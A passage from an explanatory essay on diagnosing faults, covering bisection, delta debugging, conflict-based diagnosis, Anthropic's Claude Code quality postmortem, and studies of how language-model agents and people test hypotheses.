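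| Result with changes 1–10 | Hypotheses left if exactly one change is at fault | Hypotheses left if any number may be |
|---|---|---|
| The tool works | 10 (1 bit) | 1,023 (10 bits) |
| The tool fails | 10 (1 bit) | 1,047,552 (0.001 bits) |

A failure in the first ten changes rules out the second ten if only one change can be at fault. If several can be, any of the second ten may still be faulty, and the engineer has eliminated only the 1,023 combinations that lie entirely within the second ten. Similarly, Anthropic's discovery that it had set the default effort too low was no reason to think that the reasoning history was intact.

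If the changes act independently, the engineer can test each one separately, which takes 20 tests instead of one for each of the million combinations. Some combinations are also much more likely than others. If each change has a 1% chance of doing harm, a tool that has got worse has exactly one harmful change 91% of the time. If each has a 10% chance, the figure is only 31%. Looking for one fault is therefore reasonable in a product whose changes rarely do harm, as long as the engineer tests again after repairing it.

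### Bisection

When changes happen in order, programmers often look for a fault by bisection. They test the version halfway between an old one that works and a new one that doesn't, then repeat with the half where the fault must have begun. This is the even-split rule from the lettuce cabinet, applied to a timeline. MindStudio, a software company, describes a subscriber named Patel whom Claude Code had overcharged. He searched his projects and their saved changes this way until he found the trigger, the text "hermes.md" in the description of a recent change.

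When there are several faults, bisection finds only one at a time. Suppose a programmer can run Claude Code as it was on any date, with tasks that reliably show whether it is worse than on 1 March. She knows the 18 April version is worse. She tests the midpoint, 25 March, and that version is worse too, because of the lower effort setting. She then tests 13, 7 and 4 March, which are also worse, and 2 and 3 March, which are not. After six tests she knows the trouble began on 4 March, but she has not tested any date between 25 March and 18 April.

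If she now sets the effort to high and searches again, 25 March is good, and four more tests lead her to the deletion bug on 26 March. She finds the bug only if her tasks include a break of more than an hour. Otherwise, she would miss it and find the length limit of 16 April.

### Delta debugging

Bisection also has trouble when a failure needs two changes together. The computer scientist Andreas Zeller devised delta debugging for such cases. In 1999 he reported using it to find the one harmful change among 178,000 changed lines of a program called GDB. In a later version, which he developed with Ralf Hildebrandt, the method goes as follows:

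1. Divide the changes into two groups and test each group alone. If one group fails, keep it and discard the rest.
2. If no group fails alone, leave out one group at a time. If the remaining changes still fail, discard the group that was left out.
3. If neither step helps, divide the changes into smaller groups and repeat.

The search ends when removing any one of the remaining changes would fix the failure. For example, if an engineer has added eight lines to a system prompt, and lines 3 and 6 do harm only in combination, the search ends when only those two lines remain.

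| Lines included | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, then 5–8 | Both work | Neither half is enough, so try quarters |
| 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, then 7–8 | All work | No quarter is enough, so leave one out at a time |
| 3–8 | Fails | Discard 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4, 7, 8 | Works | The failure needs 5 or 6 |
| 3–6 | Fails | Discard 7 and 8 |
| 3, 4, 5, then 6, each alone | All work | No single line is enough |
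| 4, 5, 6 | Works | The failure needs 3 |
| 3, 5, 6 | Fails | Discard 4 |
| 3, 6 | Fails | Discard 5 and stop |

The engineer needed 16 tests, out of 255 possible combinations. An ordinary ablation, which removes one line at a time, would have been quicker for a prompt this short. It takes eight tests, and the failure disappears when either line 3 or line 6 is removed. Delta debugging saves work when there are thousands of changes and most are harmless.

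Ablation does worse if lines 3 and 6 can each cause the failure alone. Removing either line then does not fix the failure, because the other is still there, and the engineer may conclude that both are harmless. Delta debugging would find one of the two, and the engineer would have to remove it and start again to find the other.

Both methods need a clear verdict from each test. If the failure is a 3% drop in a score, each verdict in the table might take 1,900 tasks, and the whole search about 30,000.

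### Diagnosis from conflicts

Sometimes an engineer cannot freely add and remove parts and has to reason from failures that have already happened. In 1987 Raymond Reiter, and separately Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams, published methods for doing this. The methods start from a description of how each component should behave. When a prediction fails, at least one of the components it relied on must be faulty, and together those components form a conflict. This is Duhem's conclusion about hypotheses, applied to machines. Each failed prediction adds a conflict, and a diagnosis must include at least one component from every conflict.

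This example uses four components of Claude Code: the effort setting, the code that stores reasoning, the system prompt and the model servers. Three invented sessions produce three conflicts.

| Session | What went wrong | At least one of these is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March, default effort, no breaks | Shallow answers | Effort setting, servers |
| 30 March, high effort, resumed after a break | Forgot its reasons | Reasoning store, servers |
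| 17 April, high effort, no breaks | Worse code | Prompt, servers |

Nine of the 15 possible combinations of faulty components account for all three sessions. In the two simplest, either the servers alone are faulty or the other three components all are. An engineer who assumes a single fault will blame the servers, the only component involved in all three sessions, and so may mistake three small faults for one large one.

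Estimating the probabilities can lead to the same mistake. If each component has a 1% chance of being faulty, a fault in the servers is 10,000 times as likely as three separate faults. Suppose the engineer then checks the servers through the API, with a test that would miss a fault only once in 1,000 times, and finds nothing wrong. A server fault is still ten times as likely as three separate faults. But if she then finds the deletion bug in the code, one of the three faults is known and only two more are needed. Three faults are now ten times as likely as a server fault that her check missed.

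De Kleer and Williams used probabilities like these to choose the next measurement, picking the one they expected to narrow down the diagnoses most. The method can only find faults in components included in the description, so it is as vulnerable to an unlisted rival hypothesis as the lettuce grower was.

### What the company's account leaves out

There may have been a fourth fault. In Vanik's logs, Claude read 6.6 files for every edit until 12 February and 2.0 in the middle of March. But the figure was already about 3 in the last two weeks of February, before the first of Anthropic's three changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* finds that the symptoms in this analysis align closely with the three causes, and they do, but the causes came too late to explain the February drop. The figure may partly reflect the kind of task, since the logs come from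 one person's work and it had already fallen from 21.8 to 6.3 between the first and second weeks of the record.

On 6 April Cherny replied to the analysis that the lower default effort and adaptive thinking could each have reduced the model's reasoning. Adaptive thinking, which lets the model set how long it thinks at each turn, was introduced on 9 February. Only this change came early enough to explain a decline in February.

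Soon afterwards Cherny read transcripts of five sessions from another user. All had run at high effort, which ruled out the default effort setting as the cause. The model had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a software version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking and suggested switching it off. One user replied that this made a huge difference, but another still got poor results. The postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking, even as a possible cause that Anthropic had ruled out.

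InfoQ also reports a user's claim that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic removed the length limit. The user wrote a script to counteract five bad habits, and the output improved. InfoQ takes this as confirmation that the length limit did harm, but the evidence is weak because the script changed five things at once.

Only Anthropic can examine its records, and it has an interest in blaming faults it has already repaired. But it also admitted to a bad decision and to a bug that got through all its checks, which a company has little reason to invent. These admissions are more credible than its assurances that the servers were sound and that it had found every fault.

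LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) quotes Rajesh Jethwa, an executive at a software consultancy, who thinks companies should explain what changed, when, who was affected and how they will prevent it from happening again. The article says the postmortem covers all of this. The postmortem names the affected models and products, but it does not say how many users encountered each fault.

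Outsiders could have checked part of Anthropic's account by running the same tasks every day through both Claude Code and the API, with fixed settings. A drop in both during February would have suggested a cause that Anthropic has not listed. Detecting a drop as small as 3% might have taken 1,900 tasks a day, which few customers could afford.

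## AI agents that fix a fault but misdiagnose it

AI agents, language models that can run tests and act on the results, can repair a fault without finding its cause, though people tend to assume that a successful repair means the cause has been found. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave seven models simulated systems with a hidden fault. All seven scored higher on repairing the systems than on diagnosing them. Because the team had planted every fault, it knew the right answer and could check each step between an agent's experiments and its conclusion.

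### Twenty genes and one fault

Each system is an invented organism with 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity. The names are invented too, so a model can't look anything up. An agent sees only three readouts, such as an "adaptation score". At least one readout is outside its healthy range because a gene is stuck high or low, or an outside signal is stuck on.

The agent can run up to 31 experiments, in which it can block a gene, reduce its activity, raise it to its maximum or switch on a signal. It must then name the faulty part and say how it is stuck, and it can't change its answer. It can try a repair only after that, so it can't find one by trial and error and then make up a diagnosis to match.

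Each model investigated 60 organisms, which makes 420 sessions. The results for the 20 organisms of medium difficulty were:

| Agent | Diagnosis score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 10% |
| A simple program that blocks each gene once | 10% | 70% |
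| Doing nothing | – | 15% |

With only 20 organisms, Opus 4.6's diagnosis score has a margin of error of 24 percentage points, so Opus may not be better than Sonnet at diagnosis. The gap between diagnosis and repair is much clearer for both models. For GPT-4o the gap is uninformative, because doing nothing would have earned a higher repair score. Doing nothing scores above zero because in three organisms the faulty readout is so close to its healthy range that noise can push it into that range. An earlier version of the scoring program gave far too much credit for doing nothing, until a reviewer noticed and the team corrected it.

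### How a wrong diagnosis can lead to a working repair

The team's companion paper, *LUCA* (2026), reproduces a session in which Opus 4.6 blocked the genes of an easy organism in groups of five, then one at a time. After 21 experiments, it concluded that gene G012 was stuck high. Blocking G012 returned every readout to its healthy range, but the actual fault was that another gene, G018, was stuck low.

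A smaller invented system shows how this can happen. Suppose that one readout depends on two genes:

readout = 0.5 + 0.4A − 0.4B.

In a healthy organism, genes A and B both have an activity of 0.5, and the readout is 0.5. The readout rises to 0.7 if A sticks at 1 or if B sticks at 0. Suppose also that an experiment on a gene overrides any fault in it.

| Experiment | Readout if A is stuck high | Readout if B is stuck low |
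|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Block A | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Raise A to 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Block B | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Raise B to 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Suppose B is stuck low. The agent blocks A, sees the readout return to 0.5, and concludes that A was too high. Blocking A repairs the readout because it takes away as much as the fault in B had added. But the result refutes the diagnosis, because if A had been stuck high, blocking it would have taken the readout down to 0.3. The agent will notice this only if it works out what readout to expect under each diagnosis.

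The repair may also fail when conditions change. If a signal raises A from 0.5 to 1, a healthy organism's readout rises to 0.7, but with A blocked, the readout stays at 0.5.

Knowing the cause can also make a repair more likely to succeed. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), software-repair agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 48.5% of attempts without a diagnosis and 70.9% with one. Some of the gain may come from extra information, because the diagnoses drew on tests that several of the agents never saw.

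### Ruling out reasons for the misdiagnoses

Gogleva and colleagues treated the misdiagnoses as a separate failure to explain and checked possible reasons for them in turn. The percentages in the last four rows are ranges across the seven models.

| Possible reason | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents explored too little | Count the genes each agent tested | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 tested all of them |
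| No experiment could identify the fault | Simulate the experiments under each rival fault | 53 of 60 organisms were identifiable |
| Agents never met discriminating evidence | Search the session records | 91% of relevant sessions contained it |
| Models misread a decisive result | Show one result and what each of two rivals predicts | 97–100% correct |
| Models cling to a hypothesis | The same, after assigning the wrong hypothesis | 94–100% revised it |
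| Models lose the result in a long record | Show a whole record and what each rival predicts | 88–100% correct |
| Models can't work out what each rival predicts | Show the same record without the predictions | 51–74% correct |

The check on exploration is convincing for the two Claude models but less so for GPT-4o, which ran about seven experiments per session and tested only a quarter of the genes.

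To check whether the evidence for a correct diagnosis existed, the team listed each real fault's look-alikes, meaning every other fault that would have produced nearly the same starting readouts. They then simulated all 63 single experiments under each fault. The real fault had no look-alikes in 14 organisms. Experiments could separate it from all its look-alikes in another 39, but not in the remaining 7. Agents diagnosed the real fault only 12% of the time in those 7. But they diagnosed it about as often in the organisms without look-alikes (31%) as in the 39 with separable ones (30%), so confusion between similar faults can't be the whole problem. Even without look-alikes, an agent has to work out which fault would produce the readouts.

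Meeting discriminating evidence took little skill, so the 91% figure is less impressive than it sounds. In a typical organism with separable look-alikes, about 12 of the 63 experiments would distinguish the real fault from at least one look-alike, so a dozen experiments chosen at random would include one of these more than 90% of the time. An agent could easily run a discriminating test without realising it. According to *LUCA*, agents ran the deciding test in 36 of 56 sessions where a signal was stuck on, but hardly ever used the result.

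In one session, the agent blamed gene G008, although its experimental results had consistently fitted the true fault slightly better. None of those results was decisive alone, but weak results that agree can add up, as two reports from the lettuce grower's unreliable self-test did. The agent got a decisive result only after it had committed to its diagnosis and could no longer change its answer. That experiment gave a readout of 0.60, whereas a fault in G008 would have given 0.79.

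### What happened when models were given the predictions

A diagnosis score of 35% fits every reason in the table, because a model could get that score by exploring too little, misreading results or sticking with its first idea. The last two rows narrow down the reasons. Gogleva and colleagues showed each model the records of 43 sessions, all but one by Opus 4.6, and asked which of two faults was present. The two conditions differed only in whether the question included the predictions and a sentence about how much noise to expect.

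Random guessing would have scored 50% in the condition without the predictions. With 43 questions per model, four of the seven scores are too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. The team repeated both conditions with records made by Qwen 3.5 and found a similar gap, so the result does not depend on how Opus investigates.

Supplying the predictions also makes the question much easier, since a model only has to identify which set of predictions is closer to the results. The experiment therefore shows which step the models fail at, but not why. They may never have worked out how the genes affect one another, or they may have worked it out and then miscalculated. Giving them the network of connections without the predictions would help separate these explanations.

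One score does not fit the team's account. Qwen 3.5 named the true fault in 77% of the records when the question listed no candidates, but chose it from a pair only 53% of the time. A model that can do the harder task should be able to do the easier one, so something about the paired question may have lowered Qwen's score.

The five models from other companies also did better with Opus 4.6's records than with their own experiments. GPT-5.1 named the fault in 42% of Opus's records but in only 12% of its own sessions on the same organisms, while Opus scored 58% both ways. The five models therefore fail partly because they investigate poorly.

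All seven models were also bad at recognising uninformative results. When a single result fitted both faults about equally well, they correctly answered "undetermined" only 30% to 53% of the time. An agent that favours one fault on such evidence will often settle on a diagnosis too early.

### Pushing a gene both ways

The agent also tested the true cause in both directions, increasing it in one experiment and decreasing it in another, more often in successful sessions (a rate of 0.71) than in failed ones (0.04).

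The small example shows why this could help. If B is stuck low, blocking it changes nothing, but raising it lowers the readout from 0.7 to 0.3. A healthy gene would respond to both interventions. An agent that only blocks B may conclude that B has no effect on the readout and rule it out.

But the two rates don't show that testing in both directions causes success. An agent that already suspects the right gene will test it more thoroughly, so that suspicion could explain both the extra test and the correct diagnosis. Across models, two-way testing in general was not associated with success. DeepSeek V3 did the most, at a rate of 0.43, and diagnosed 22% of the 60 organisms, while Opus 4.6 did the least, at 0.20, and diagnosed 53%.

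Results from a comparison program in the same study are weak evidence that two-way testing helps. The program blocks and raises every gene in turn, without first selecting likely causes. Testing 20 genes both ways takes 40 experiments, which is over the budget, and the program diagnosed none of the easy organisms and 10% of the medium ones. In the hard organisms, only 15 genes can be tested, so 30 experiments are enough, and the program scored 55%, higher than any of the language models. But hard organisms differ in other ways too, and finding a fault among 15 genes is easier than among 20. A better test would randomly assign agents to receive either the missing experiment on the true cause or an extra experiment on a different gene.

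### Wason's three numbers

People also run tests that could not show them to be wrong. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Peter Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. They had to find the rule by writing other sets of three numbers, with their reasons, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

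A student who guesses that the numbers must go up in twos might test 8, 10, 12. Wason will say that it fits his rule, as he will for every other set that goes up in twos, because the rule only requires increasing order. The student can refute the guess only by testing a set that breaks it but fits the rule, such as 1, 2, 10. A set that breaks both, such as 6, 4, 2, doesn't show whether the guess is too narrow.

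Only six students gave the right rule at their first attempt. On average, they had tested 1.79 sets that conflicted with their ideas for every set that fitted those ideas. For the 22 whose first answer was wrong, the ratio was 0.24. These students had also stopped sooner, after an average of 3.7 sets, compared with 8 for the six who were right. More than half the time, a student who had just learned that a rule was wrong then tested another set that fitted it.

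Psychologists call this preference for agreeable evidence confirmation bias, but Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that testing a set that fits a guess can refute the guess if it is too broad. If the rule were "increasing even numbers" and the guess were "increasing numbers", then 1, 2, 3 would fit the guess but break the rule. The strategy looks worse in Wason's task than it generally is, because the starting example, 2, 4, 6, leads people to guess too narrowly.

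### The same game with language models

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven models (counting a model with reasoning on and off as two) play 80 games like Wason's. The rule might be that all three numbers are odd, or that the middle one is the largest. In each of up to 45 rounds, the model guessed the rule and tested a set of numbers. Every model mostly tested sets that fitted its guess, with ratios from 0.14 to 0.72 on Wason's measure. The models solved from 6% of games (Qwen3-8B without reasoning) to 73% (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

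Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. The first was to pick a property of the last set and test a set with the opposite property. The second was to look for two rules at once, one for the sets that fit and one for those that don't. Both tended to reduce confirmation bias. Among the six models that reason in writing before they answer, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. Among the other five, the first instruction raised the average from 19% to 25%, while the second lowered it to 13%.

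The team also trained models on tests that models had chosen while thinking in opposites. The trained models solved more games without special instructions, and did better at a different puzzle that involves working out which objects switch on a machine. The small Qwen3-8B also got better at correcting its mathematics. With up to five retries, it solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 competition, up from 33%.

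Less bias generally went with more success. But with reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B became more biased (its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14) and still solved more of the games (41% instead of 33%).

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses categories of things instead of the numbers in Wason's task. A game might start with three vertebrates when the rule is "animals", so the first guess is usually too narrow, as in Wason's version. Of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat won the most games (75% of 100) and GPT-5-Nano won the fewest (12%). Models that more often tested items outside their guess won more games. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests used items that fitted its guess, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without a reasoning mode.

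Bertolazzi and colleagues found problems besides bias. In failed games, the models made more guesses that only partly overlapped with the rule, and some guesses were about spelling, such as that every name had exactly three vowels. GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one guess of this kind in 92% of the games it lost.

### Why the studies blame different steps

Jhaveri and colleagues blame the models' choice of tests, and Bertolazzi and colleagues blame both the tests and the guesses. Gogleva and colleagues found that agents had usually run a useful test but did not use the result. Much of this difference comes from the tasks. In Wason's game, it is easy to see what a guess predicts, since anyone can check whether 8, 10, 12 goes up in twos. The hard part is thinking of a test that could refute the guess. In a network of 20 genes, about a fifth of the experiments can separate similar faults, so an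 agent will run one sooner or later, but working out what each fault predicts is much harder.

The evidence on how readily people and models give up wrong hypotheses seems to conflict. Wason's students often went on testing a rule they knew was wrong, whereas nearly all the models in the gene study gave up a wrong hypothesis after seeing a result against it. But the researchers had given the models that hypothesis. A model may be less likely to give up a conclusion it reached itself, and the experiment did not test this.

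The studies also differ in how well they support their explanations. Jhaveri and colleagues changed the models' instructions and found that success changed too, which is better evidence of a cause than the correlation in *FALSIFYBENCH*. This evidence isn't conclusive, because telling a model to think in opposites may help in other ways, such as by giving it more varied ideas.

Other agents fail at several of these steps. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined agents that trace faults in large software systems. Some never gathered the decisive evidence, some misread it, and some overrode it with reasoning unsupported by the data. A model's prior beliefs can also interfere. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), Claude agents answered 95% of questions about biological data correctly, but often gave the same answer after researchers changed the data. They responded more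 to reversed evidence when the researchers hid the gene names. Gogleva and colleagues avoided that influence by inventing the names.

### Newer models

The strongest model in the gene study, Opus 4.6, dates from February 2026, and laboratories have since released much stronger ones. Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a chemical version of the problem. The agents had five rounds of experiments to identify which of 20 mechanisms was driving a reaction. Weaker models could often describe how the rival mechanisms differed, but were less reliable at turning those differences into contrasting predictions. The strongest models did well at both.

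This suggests that the gap may be closing, but Kuroki and colleagues made the task easier in one respect. After each experiment, a program showed the agent how well each of the 20 mechanisms fitted the data, so the agent could interpret the result without deriving predictions. Their prediction score measures how specific the predictions were, not whether they were right.

*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) tested even newer models on 52 problems from real laboratory records. The agents designed their own experiments, and a program returned readings taken or calculated from the records. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 45.0 out of 100 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40.2, while a route that experts had drawn from the records averaged 97.8. An agent gets no points for a problem if it misses any essential part of the answer.

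Opus 5.5's most common mistake in deciding what to do was to accept a mechanism without running a test that could distinguish it from its rivals. Opus 4.6 had usually run such a test in the gene study, where these tests were plentiful and required few resources. In these laboratories, experiments use up scarce materials, and the budget covers testing only a few plausible hypotheses. An agent there is unlikely to find decisive evidence by chance, so it has to work out what the rival hypotheses predict before it chooses an experiment.
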